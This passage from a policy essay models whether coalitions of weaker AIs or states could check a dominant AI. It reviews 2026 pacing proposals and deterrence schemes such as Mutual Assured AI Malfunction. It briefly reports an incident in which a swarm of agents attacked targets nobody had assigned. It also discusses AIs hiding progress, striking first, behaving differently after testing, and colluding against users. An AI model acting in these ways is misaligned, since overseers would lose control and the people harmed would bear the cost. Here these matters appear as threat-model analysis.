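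If companies share their methods for securing systems, the closest follower's lag matters more than the average lag. This is encouraging because the leading companies have been close to one another, but a company that had just secured its own systems might prefer to keep its method to itself or sell it. The calculation also leaves out any joint counterattack, in which the coalition's total strength would matter.

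The model also leaves out how much more capable the leader is when it attacks. Bostrom's case of a six-month lead shows why this might matter. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it can drive most of its own improvement, and then only three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence three months before the follower can drive most of its own improvement. The lag is still six months, as in the table of doubling times, but the gap in capability has become enormous. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model treats this case like any other six-month lag. They accept that the result would change if the odds of winning depended on relative capability, and suggest adding a contest success function.

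They also leave out humans. They think a war between an AI and humanity would look more like a conventional war, in which lag has no obvious meaning. The model therefore excludes many of the members a coalition would need to check a dominant AI, including every government.

### Could any AI beat everyone?

Some sceptics doubt that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that wealth, military power and business revenue are unequally distributed, but that a single owner, country or company rarely has more than 80 per cent of any of them. They expect power among AIs to be distributed similarly. AIs might gain power by merging or coordinating almost perfectly, but the sceptics expect this ability to improve gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond.

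The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a coalition can fail long before one party has 80 per cent. In the example of four weaker parties, resistance stops being worthwhile when the leader has about 60 per cent of the total strength, or about 49 per cent if the parties can't be sure of one another. A sceptic also needs a reason to compare AIs with companies instead of species, since human beings came to dominate other large animals completely.

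Sceptics also argue that an AI that could take over might not want to. War destroys things and can go wrong, so an AI might get richer by trading within the law. If humans are too weak to threaten it, it has little to gain from defeating them. Critics reply that humans would still be a threat as long as they could build another AI with different goals. They add that an AI with very large ambitions, such as collecting most of the sun's energy, might consider the losses from a war on Earth trivial. An AI that expected its lead to be temporary would also have a reason to use it quickly.

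This last reply depends on how the gap changes. If an AI expects followers to catch up in four months, it may attack now or not at all. If it expects to pull further ahead each year, it can trade peacefully while its advantage grows. Weaker parties might then see nothing to resist until they were too weak to resist it. A growing gap could therefore make an early attack less likely but a later one harder to prevent.

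### From a test score to a chance of winning

No published study converts a benchmark gap into a chance of winning a struggle between AIs, though the mathematics would be easy to adapt. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. Hirshleifer's difference formula has the same form, with an opponent in place of the task. CAISI scores GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

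Suppose a fight worked the same way and GPT-5.5 would beat DeepSeek 14 times out of 15, though we have no evidence for either assumption. Four models like DeepSeek would together have a 22 per cent chance of winning if their strengths add up, as in the earlier model, but only about 7 per cent if a group is no better than its best member. We can't tell from benchmarks which is closer to the truth, because nobody tests models as allies against a stronger one.

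An average score can also hide a gap in the one skill that could decide a conflict. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent because the test gives credit for partial progress. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

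How much a lead matters also depends on whether the weaker model can retry after failing. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven. If it could fail without consequences, Kimi K3 could try ten times and have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, similar to a stronger model's chance on a single attempt. The exercise had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a defender who noticed the first failure and fixed the vulnerability, Kimi K3's chance would stay near 10 per cent.

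## Would limiting the gap keep a checking coalition possible?

If a large lead discourages resistance, governments could try to keep the lead small, but they would first have to decide what to limit. A ceiling on absolute capability would ban any system above a certain level. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill of this kind, which would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A ceiling on the lead would limit how far the strongest system could be ahead of the next strongest. Governments could also limit the leader's strength relative to all the others combined.

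In the four-party model, only relative strength determines whether joint resistance is worthwhile. The table applies the measures to three invented cases, with decisiveness set to 2.

| Leader's strength | Strengths of the others | Leader divided by next strongest | Leader divided by all others combined | Coalition's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One party with 8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 39% |
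| 10 | Four parties with 8 each | 1.25 | 0.31 | 91% |
| 10 | Ten parties with 2 each | 5 | 0.5 | 80% |

A limit on absolute capability would treat all three leaders alike. A limit on the lead would stop the leader with ten small rivals, even though those rivals could probably beat it together. It might also allow the leader with a single strong rival, even though that leader is the hardest of the three to beat.

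A ceiling on absolute capability could still narrow the gap over time. If the leader had to stop at a fixed level while its followers kept improving, a follower four months behind would reach that level four months later. But the leader could keep buying hardware to run more copies of its best permitted system.

None of the proposals described below would limit relative strength. To set such a limit, a regulator would need a measure of strength, which nobody has yet, and would have to guess which parties would join a coalition. The limit would at least give the leader a reason to help the others, because the leader could grow stronger only if they did.

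### Leaving a margin

In the earlier example (V = 10, b = 3 and a = 2), resisting is worthwhile as long as the leader is no more than about 1.53 times as strong as everyone else combined, so a regulator might set the limit at 1.5. But the leader could then raise b, its offer to those who give in, from 3 to 4. The break-even ratio would fall to about 1.22, and the coalition would dissolve without the leader becoming any stronger or exceeding the limit.

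The coalition's own weaknesses also lower the ratio. The table converts the results of earlier sections, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Highest ratio at which resistance holds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.53 |
| The leader raises its offer to 4 | 1.22 |
| One of the four parties stays out | 1.15 |
| Each party has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the leader | 0.94 |
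| One of the four parties joins the leader | 0.90 |
| Bystanders share the benefits of victory | 0.68 |

Limiting the leader to two-thirds of the others' combined strength would still work despite any one of these problems, but not several at once. At that limit, the leader would hold 40 per cent of all the strength in the system. European powers tended to react to a leading land power when it held a third.

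The limit also has to allow for growth between inspections. Suppose a leader is as strong as all the others combined and doubles its strength every four months, while the others double theirs every five. After a year, the leader is 1.52 times as strong as they are, which is almost the break-even ratio. If inspections are annual, the others could still be able to check the leader at one inspection but no longer have reason to resist it by the next.

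### Strengthening the followers

Governments can lower the ratio by raising K, the combined strength of the others. The quickest way is to give followers access to the leader's systems, as Forethought proposes for middle powers. A contract or treaty would have to guarantee this access, and the Fable 5 cut-off showed how fast a government can end it. Access that the leader can withdraw may help against a third party, but it adds nothing to a coalition's strength against the leader.

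Access can even make the coalition less willing to fight, because it makes life under the leader better. Suppose access raises the four parties' combined strength from 4 to 5. If nothing else changed, they would resist a leader of strength up to 7.6, rather than 6.1. But if access also improves life under the leader enough to raise b from 3 to 4, the limit falls back to 6.1, where it was without access.

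Open weights avoid the problem of withdrawal and need no enforcement after release, because a developer can't recall a model that others have downloaded. China's government is the most prominent advocate of open weights. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged countries in July to use open-source AI, and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Nobody can force a developer to release its next model, though, and it might stop just when its models become strong enough to matter. Followers also need hardware to run a released model, and the leader can study that model too.

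Pooling development, as in the capability club or Leicht's programme, leaves fewer, larger parties, which have less reason to rely on others to check the leader. Members would have to commit their resources in advance, or the leader could lure members away.

Pooling with the leader has the opposite effect. Suppose the leader has a strength of 4 and its rivals have 3, 1 and 1, so the leader is 0.8 times as strong as the others combined. If it merges with its closest rival, the new leader has a strength of 7 and is 3.5 times as strong as the remaining two combined. Some people who believe an AI lead could be decisive want states to do something similar. Amadori and colleagues describe proposals for a group of democracies allied with the United States to stay ahead and then press other countries to accept limits on the spread of advanced AI. In one version, the group would promise in return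 not to interfere in those countries and to share the benefits. The outsiders would have to trust this promise, since they could no longer do much if the group broke it.

### Making a lead matter less

Better defences lower the decisiveness exponent, a. Lowering it from 2 to 1 raises the break-even ratio in the example from 1.53 to 2.33. Hendrycks wants developers to build secure infrastructure for cooperation among AIs early. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect heavy investment to favour defenders.

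Defence needs less enforcement than the other measures, because each party can repair its own systems without anyone's permission. Governments could still require companies that run power grids or data centres to make these repairs. Defence might fail if AIs find new ways to attack faster than people can install repairs. In the model, lower decisiveness also works against the coalition if the leader is very generous.

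Who builds the defences also matters. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. These fixes make it harder for criminals or a rogue AI to steal its models. If Anthropic or one of its models became dominant, the same fixes would make it harder for others to catch up by theft or to shut the models down.

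### Slowing the leader

The remaining option is to slow the growth of L. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It had 1,134 signers at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signers wanted the means to coordinate later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

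The signers were concerned with "frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), so their focus was the speed of the leading companies, not the gap between them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they wanted a joint solution because no company believed it could risk slowing down alone.

A slowdown that affects everyone equally may leave the leader's relative advantage unchanged. Suppose each side's strength doubles every four months and a follower is four months behind, so the leader is twice as strong. If both now double every eight months, the leader is still twice as strong, and the follower's lag grows to eight months. The slowdown reduces the leader's advantage only if the follower can stay four months behind by copying the leader's methods, in which case the leader would be about 1.4 times as strong. Even without copying,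 the absolute difference in strength would grow half as fast. That would give a coalition more time if the outcome of a conflict depends on this difference, as Hirshleifer's difference formula assumes.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a slower pace but less copying. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. He also cited an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed three steps:

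- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Companies would continue to train models but spend more time making them safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

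He also wants to preserve the American lead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Both would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up, so the plan would slow the leading American companies while widening the gap between the United States and China.

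The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, said the plan was meant to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

Other AI companies were mostly supportive. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, and Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal. Elon Musk endorsed it as well, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases while research continued could be worse for a coalition than no slowdown, because the leader would keep improving its systems in private while its rivals had less to buy or copy and governments knew less about what those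 systems could do.

### Waiting before the next model

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for the most advanced AI companies. The law would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build its successor. According to Diario TI, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

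This limit could affect the gap more than a general slowdown would. Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that once AI does most AI research, a small lead will grow faster and faster, because the best system is also the best at improving itself. Some evidence suggests this has begun. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about the plan, reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't properly check this.

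Whether a waiting period narrows the gap depends on which models trigger it. Anthropic's rule applies to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same test, only the company in front would have to wait, and the others could use their new models immediately until they caught up. If every large company had to wait after each new model, they would all slow down together. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which would help them catch up under either rule.

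His outline also includes something close to a ceiling, in which an agency such as CAISI could block a model that crosses a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but doesn't suggest any thresholds. Followers would have time to catch up while the leader was stuck at a threshold, but a leader that improved its safety quickly could continue, however far behind the others were.

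Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. If strength doubles every four months, a company that stopped improving for six weeks while its rivals continued would lose about a fifth of its strength relative to theirs. The real effect was probably smaller, because Anthropic delayed only one training run and released two new models the same month. If OpenAI was ahead at the time, the delay would have widened the gap between first and second place and left a coalition against OpenAI with a weaker member.

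Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay because nobody outside knew the original date, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says companies are not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. A limit on the gap would require even better access, since evaluators would have to compare rival companies' unreleased models.

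### What governments agreed

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These measures could help governments notice a dangerous lead, but they don't limit one.

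Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that month to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. It could help both countries learn about the same danger at the same time, though it wouldn't change either country's strength. In the model, a coalition can hold out against a stronger leader when its members share this kind of knowledge than when they rely on private estimates.

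The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails". Trump told NBC that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told other leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle superintelligence. Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

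Three days before the meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the dispute over chips and export controls as unresolved. Of these government measures, only the chip restrictions directly change a gap, and they widen it.

### The case for a larger gap

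A leader needs some lead to slow down safely. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company six months ahead can wait 90 days without risking its place, but a company one month ahead can't. At worst, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead over China, since American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. The blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

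A less careful company might then take the lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so a company that slows down alone can't expect its rivals to wait. A change of leader would not by itself prevent a coalition from forming. A careless leader with a careful rival close behind may be easier to check than a careful leader far ahead of everyone. But if the careless company loses control of its AI, the coalition will have to act at short notice.

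Close rivals also have more reason to race. With decisiveness at 2, an extra 1 per cent of strength raises a side's chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points if the two sides are equal, but by only 0.18 points if one is three times as strong as the other. Cutting corners on safety to get slightly ahead is therefore most tempting when the race is close. Close rivals may also be more inclined to fight, although in Polborn and Polborn's model they can be less inclined to if a war between equals would destroy most of what they are fighting over.

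A limit on relative strength avoids some of this conflict. If a leader has a strength of 10 and four others have 5 each, the leader is twice as strong as its nearest rival and has room to slow down. Together, the others are twice as strong as the leader and would beat it four times in five. Even if bystanders share the benefits of victory, each of the four does slightly better by fighting than by leaving the fight to the other three. Capping the leader at 1.5 times the strength of the next system would forbid this arrangement.

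The other major worry is that strengthening followers will spread dangerous abilities. A small group with a powerful model could carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon even if it couldn't dominate anyone. In September, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a badly behaved swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. If open models stay four months behind, anyone with enough hardware could run such a swarm four months after the leader can.

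If each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and these chances are independent, the yearly risk is about 5 per cent with five holders and 39 per cent with fifty. Giving a few large parties secure access is therefore safer than releasing the weights to everyone. It would also produce a coalition with less free-riding, though it would leave most countries dependent on those parties.

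### Rivals with the same faults

Extra strength helps a coalition only if the AIs that provide it oppose the leader. Copies of the leader's system are the least reliable, because they share its goals and flaws. Suppose a leader of strength 4 faces four parties of strength 1, two of which run copies of its model. The sides are equal at first. If the two copies join the leader, it has 6 against 2, and the coalition's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Sharing access to a frontier system could therefore make the ratio of strengths look safer while adding members that will change sides.

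AIs with different faults may be more useful. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who consults several AIs before making a decision. Each AI tries to influence the decision to serve its own goals, which don't quite match hers. The paper proves that competition between the AIs can still give her nearly as good a result as one perfectly aligned AI would, provided that some weighted average of the AIs' utility functions is close to her own.

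Their example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose three companies each sell one drug, and each company's AI scores treatments as the doctor would but adds 0.3 to its own company's drug. The average of the three scores adds 0.1 to every drug, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor would. But if she can also prescribe nothing, the average is still biased by 0.1 towards prescribing a drug. Averaging cancels the companies' biases towards their own drugs but not the bias towards drugs that they share. Similarly, if every AI were biased towards giving AIs more power, consulting more of them would not remove that bias.

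Collina and colleagues prove their result for three kinds of user:

- One user knows how each AI will respond in any conversation and makes the best use of all of them. She does as well as with an aligned AI if such an AI could have led her to the best action.
- Another follows a simple rule, reporting honestly how good she currently thinks each action is and usually choosing the best. She does nearly as well if conversation with an aligned AI would give her a good estimate of each action's value.
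- A third tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one. Her guarantee needs no further assumptions about the decisions she faces.

They also tested whether a mixture of flawed AIs can come closer to a person's values than any one of them. They used a language model with a hand-written prompt to stand in for a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, then produced up to 100 imperfect versions by rewording the prompt. The best weighted mixture matched the original judgements substantially better than the best single version. They found the same with film ratings, using average human ratings as the target. But AIs from companies that use similar training methods may share large errors, unlike the small, scattered errors produced by rewording a prompt.

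The proofs also assume that developers fix their AIs' behaviour in advance, which wouldn't hold for an AI that behaved well in tests and differently afterwards. Each developer must also act for itself, so the proofs don't apply if AIs collude against the user. Finally, the user must be free to choose, and the AIs can influence her only through what they tell her. This rules out a leader that can seize her computers.

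The model assumes that all the AIs have the same information, and a capability gap can break that assumption. Rivals can expose a misleading answer only if they know enough to correct it. If only the leading AI understands a new weapon or a flaw in a power grid, a government that consults ten weaker AIs must still rely on the leader's account.

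## When would a checking coalition have to act?

If nobody limits the leader's growth, a coalition has to act before the leader reaches the break-even strength, at which the weaker parties no longer have reason to resist. Suppose the four weaker parties have a combined strength of 4, the leader also has 4, and the break-even strength is 6.1. If the leader's strength doubles every year while theirs stays the same, the leader will reach 6.1 in log₂(6.1/4) years, or about 7.3 months. A coalition that needs six months to form must therefore start within about 1.3 months.

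The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Resistance stops paying | Latest start for a coalition that needs six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | In 7.3 months | In 1.3 months |
| The leader's strength doubles every 6 months | In 3.7 months | 2.3 months ago |
| The leader's strength doubles every 24 months | In 14.7 months | In 8.7 months |
| The leader starts at 3 | In 12.3 months | In 6.3 months |
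| The leader starts at 5 | In 3.5 months | 2.5 months ago |
| The leader raises its offer from 3 to 4 | In 3.5 months | 2.5 months ago |
| Each party has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the leader | 1 month ago | 7 months ago |

If the parties know only that the leader's current strength is between 3 and 5 and its doubling time is between 6 and 24 months, the deadline could be anywhere from less than two months to about two years away.

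The doubling time is particularly hard to estimate if the weaker parties are growing too, because it then depends on the difference between two growth rates. If the leader's strength doubles every four months and the weaker parties' every six, the ratio between them doubles every 12 months, as in the example. If the weaker parties' strength doubles every five months instead, the deadline is about 12 months away, and if it doubles every four and a half, the deadline is 22 months away. An error of two weeks in the weaker parties' doubling time can therefore move the deadline by almost ten months.

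Planning for the average deadline would be a mistake. Suppose doubling times of 6, 12 and 24 months are equally likely, which puts the average deadline about 8.6 months away. A coalition that needs six months would be too late in one of the three cases if it started now, but in two if it waited the two and a half months that the average appears to allow.

Six months is also fast by historical standards. The coalition that expelled Iraq from Kuwait launched its first air strikes five and a half months after the August 1990 invasion, even with the world's strongest state on its side. Permanent institutions take longer. France proposed the European Coal and Steel Community in May 1950, six countries signed the treaty eleven months later, and the Community's institutions began work in the summer of 1952.

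A coalition can meet the deadline and still do worse than if it had acted earlier. In the original example, fighting is worth 5.0 to each party today, 3.3 in six months and 3.0 at the deadline, when it is worth no more than giving in.

### Before anyone knows who will win

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up in power. For example, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it builds superintelligence first. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, but once one of them has built superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share.

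Both options give 20 per cent on average, so the argument depends on the first part of the world's resources being worth more to a state than the last. That seems plausible for a state that mostly wants to survive and prosper, but less so for one that wants to dominate. Suppose a state values a share of the total at the square root of that share. A sure 20 per cent is then worth 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.2. The state would accept an equal split with one rival as long as it thought its own chance of winning everything was below 71 per cent. If its valuation were closer to proportional, with the share raised to the power 0.9, it would refuse the split once it thought its chance was above 54 per cent. A state that is already ahead may think its chance exceeds either threshold.

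A deal is still possible after that, but on worse terms for the follower. If each side values a share at its square root, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept any share above 64 per cent, and a follower with a 20 per cent chance would accept anything above 4 per cent. The leader demands everything only when it is certain to win. Overconfidence is a more immediate obstacle. If both states think they have a 75 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 56 per cent, and no division can satisfy both.

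All this assumes that the winner will keep its promise, which is the commitment problem again. Uncertainty about who will win gives both sides a reason to sign an agreement, but not to comply with it after winning. The most useful early agreements would therefore limit what the winner is able to do, for example by keeping data centres and chip factories spread across several countries.

The same reasoning applies within a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who would gain from AI, those people will have more reason and more power to oppose restrictions.

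Acting early also helps because treaties can take years to negotiate, and heads of government and company leaders usually stay in office for years. A superintelligence might not shorten either of these timelines much. Middle powers have another reason to hurry, since their leverage in Forethought's plan shrinks as the United States needs them less. Agreed rules can also last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty has governed space for nearly 60 years with little change, but a badly designed early agreement on AI could be equally hard to replace.

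### The case for waiting

No AI has yet come close to dominating everyone else, and many governments don't expect one to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers misjudge their position because they don't realise how far and how fast AI is advancing. A government that sees no danger won't make sacrifices to avert it. The coalition against Iraq, by contrast, formed quickly because everyone could see that Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

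Waiting may also make an agreement easier to design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that people should leave some problems until AI can help. It expects future systems to broker deals between rivals and check compliance without revealing secrets. Both abilities would help a coalition, provided they arrive before the deadline and its members don't depend on the leader's AI for them.

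The choice between acting early and late changes if the parties can prepare without fighting. Suppose they will learn in three months whether the leader is dangerous. If it is harmless and they leave it alone, they keep their full independence, worth 10. Their chance of winning a fight is the same whether or not the leader is dangerous. The remaining numbers come from the dating example.

| Policy | Payoff if the leader is dangerous | Payoff if it is harmless |
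|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prepare a coalition now and decide in three months | 4.1 | 10 |
| Do nothing until the evidence arrives | 3.0 | 10 |

In the last row, the coalition needs six more months to form after the evidence arrives. By then fighting is worth only 2.6, so the parties give in. Fighting now is better than preparing only if they are more than about 85 per cent sure that the leader is dangerous. But even if they think the chance is only 20 per cent, preparing is worthwhile as long as each of them gives up less than about 0.2 to do it.

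This favours preparing early over acting early, but it generously assumes that the evidence will become that clear and that the leader won't see the preparations as a threat and respond to them. Even a harmless leader might become dangerous if it expected an attack.

### Why a known deadline is dangerous

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have shown that an expected shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose two sides dispute gains worth 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each side values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, the whole stream is worth 10. A conflict costs each side 2, and the winner takes everything. One side has a 50 per cent chance of winning today but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on. Fighting now is worth

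0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3

If the declining side keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the full 1. From next year, the rival will offer only enough to prevent a fight, which is what fighting would be worth by then. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 − 2) = 1.9

The declining side prefers to fight now. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 45 per cent, peace would be worth up to 3.25 to it, and the rival could avoid a war by offering enough. Below about 42 per cent, no offer would be enough.

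Fighting is wasteful, since the two sides together expect 6 from it and 10 from peace. If the rising side could bind itself to hand over 40 per cent of the gains every year, it would get 6 and the declining side 4, both more than the 3 each expects from fighting. They go to war because the rising side can't make that promise believable.

The dating example is well past this tipping point. The leader's strength doubles every year, so the coalition's chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent in twelve months. The chance would stay above 42 per cent after a year only if the leader's relative strength grew by no more than about 17 per cent. Slower growth therefore postpones the deadline and can also remove the reason for attacking before it.

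A leader that knows the deadline also knows when it is most at risk. It is in danger only until the coalition's chance of winning becomes too small, so until then it has reason to hide its progress or strike first. If the parties publicly announced that they had seven months left, they might provoke the conflict they were preparing for.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. It also gives reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. An attack might not end a rival's programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly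 improving itself.

How far a follower's chances would fall is also disputed. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state can still do the leader unacceptable damage however far behind it falls in AI, so it has no deadline for acting. *Triple Risk* replies that even an unjustified fear of losing its nuclear forces could make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

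### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of preventive sabotage to keep the peace. They argue that a state has reason to sabotage a rival whether it expects the rival to control a superintelligence or to lose control of it. If every state knows this, none should try to build one alone.

In the dating example, the main advantage of a single state that can act alone is speed, because it doesn't need six months to assemble a coalition. But it also bears the risk of retaliation alone, which again encourages buck-passing.

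Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to remain stable on its own. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because either might have been tempted to attack if it felt safe from retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their most advanced AI projects. They also want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, so that nobody mistakes a limited response for the start of a wider war. Inspections could distinguish such a project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services, and AI inspectors might eventually reveal only whether a site complies. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the standoff as temporary, because states that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept more transparency.

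*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. It considers the case in which the United States leads and China has to decide whether to intervene.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
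| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities of these claims gives about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence of this kind will slow AI by at least six months. This result is sensitive to the estimates. It would be 51 per cent if each claim had a probability of 80 per cent, and about 13 per cent if each had a probability of 50 per cent.

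By Delaney's reasoning, the first two claims also depend on timing. If AI advances too fast, China may notice the danger too late, but if it advances slowly, China may expect to keep up and see no need to intervene. Deterrence works best if the decisive phase lasts months to years. China might also miss the danger because many influential people there doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

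Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think such deterrence could slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. They think it would matter most if strong evidence emerged that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage was imminent. They also warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of open military attack, a dangerously unstable situation. A leader that fortifies its data centres against criminals could therefore unintentionally make war more likely.

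Some supporters would extend the arrangement to many states. An international organisation would gather most advanced AI chips in a few monitored facilities, and its member states would share the power to switch them off. Perhaps 30 per cent of the members could order a shutdown, so a great power and its allies couldn't protect a dangerous project by outvoting everyone else. States would keep their own means of intervention in case someone took control of the organisation.

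An international organisation that pooled states' AI chips would resemble the AI Leviathan that Hendrycks proposed, with states in place of AIs. It would spread the burden of acting and give small states some influence. But the leader would have to agree to put its chips where others can switch them off, and it has most reason to agree while it is unsure of winning. The organisation would also control more computing power than any country, so its members would have to check it too.

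### When everyone can see the leader's progress

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about the same incentives. It assumes that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If progress is predictable or rivals can observe it, they will eventually realise they will lose everything unless they act. They are then likely to attack the leader's programme, starting a highly destructive war between superpowers. If they don't attack, the leader eventually gains a decisive strategic advantage or loses control of its AI.

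Visibility thus has opposite effects in the two accounts. For Hendrycks and colleagues, it lets states deter a dangerous project and leave the rest alone. In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, the followers learn from it that they are running out of time. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leader can still stop when it sees that others are alarmed. A government in charge of one national project could stop more easily than one whose companies are competing.

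Middle powers have little influence over the outcome in this account. They can make what *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls the "Vassal's Wager": allying with a superpower and hoping that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a great war. If the chances of these were 60, 70 and 80 per cent, all three would happen about a third of the time, and even then the vassal would have no protection against its patron.

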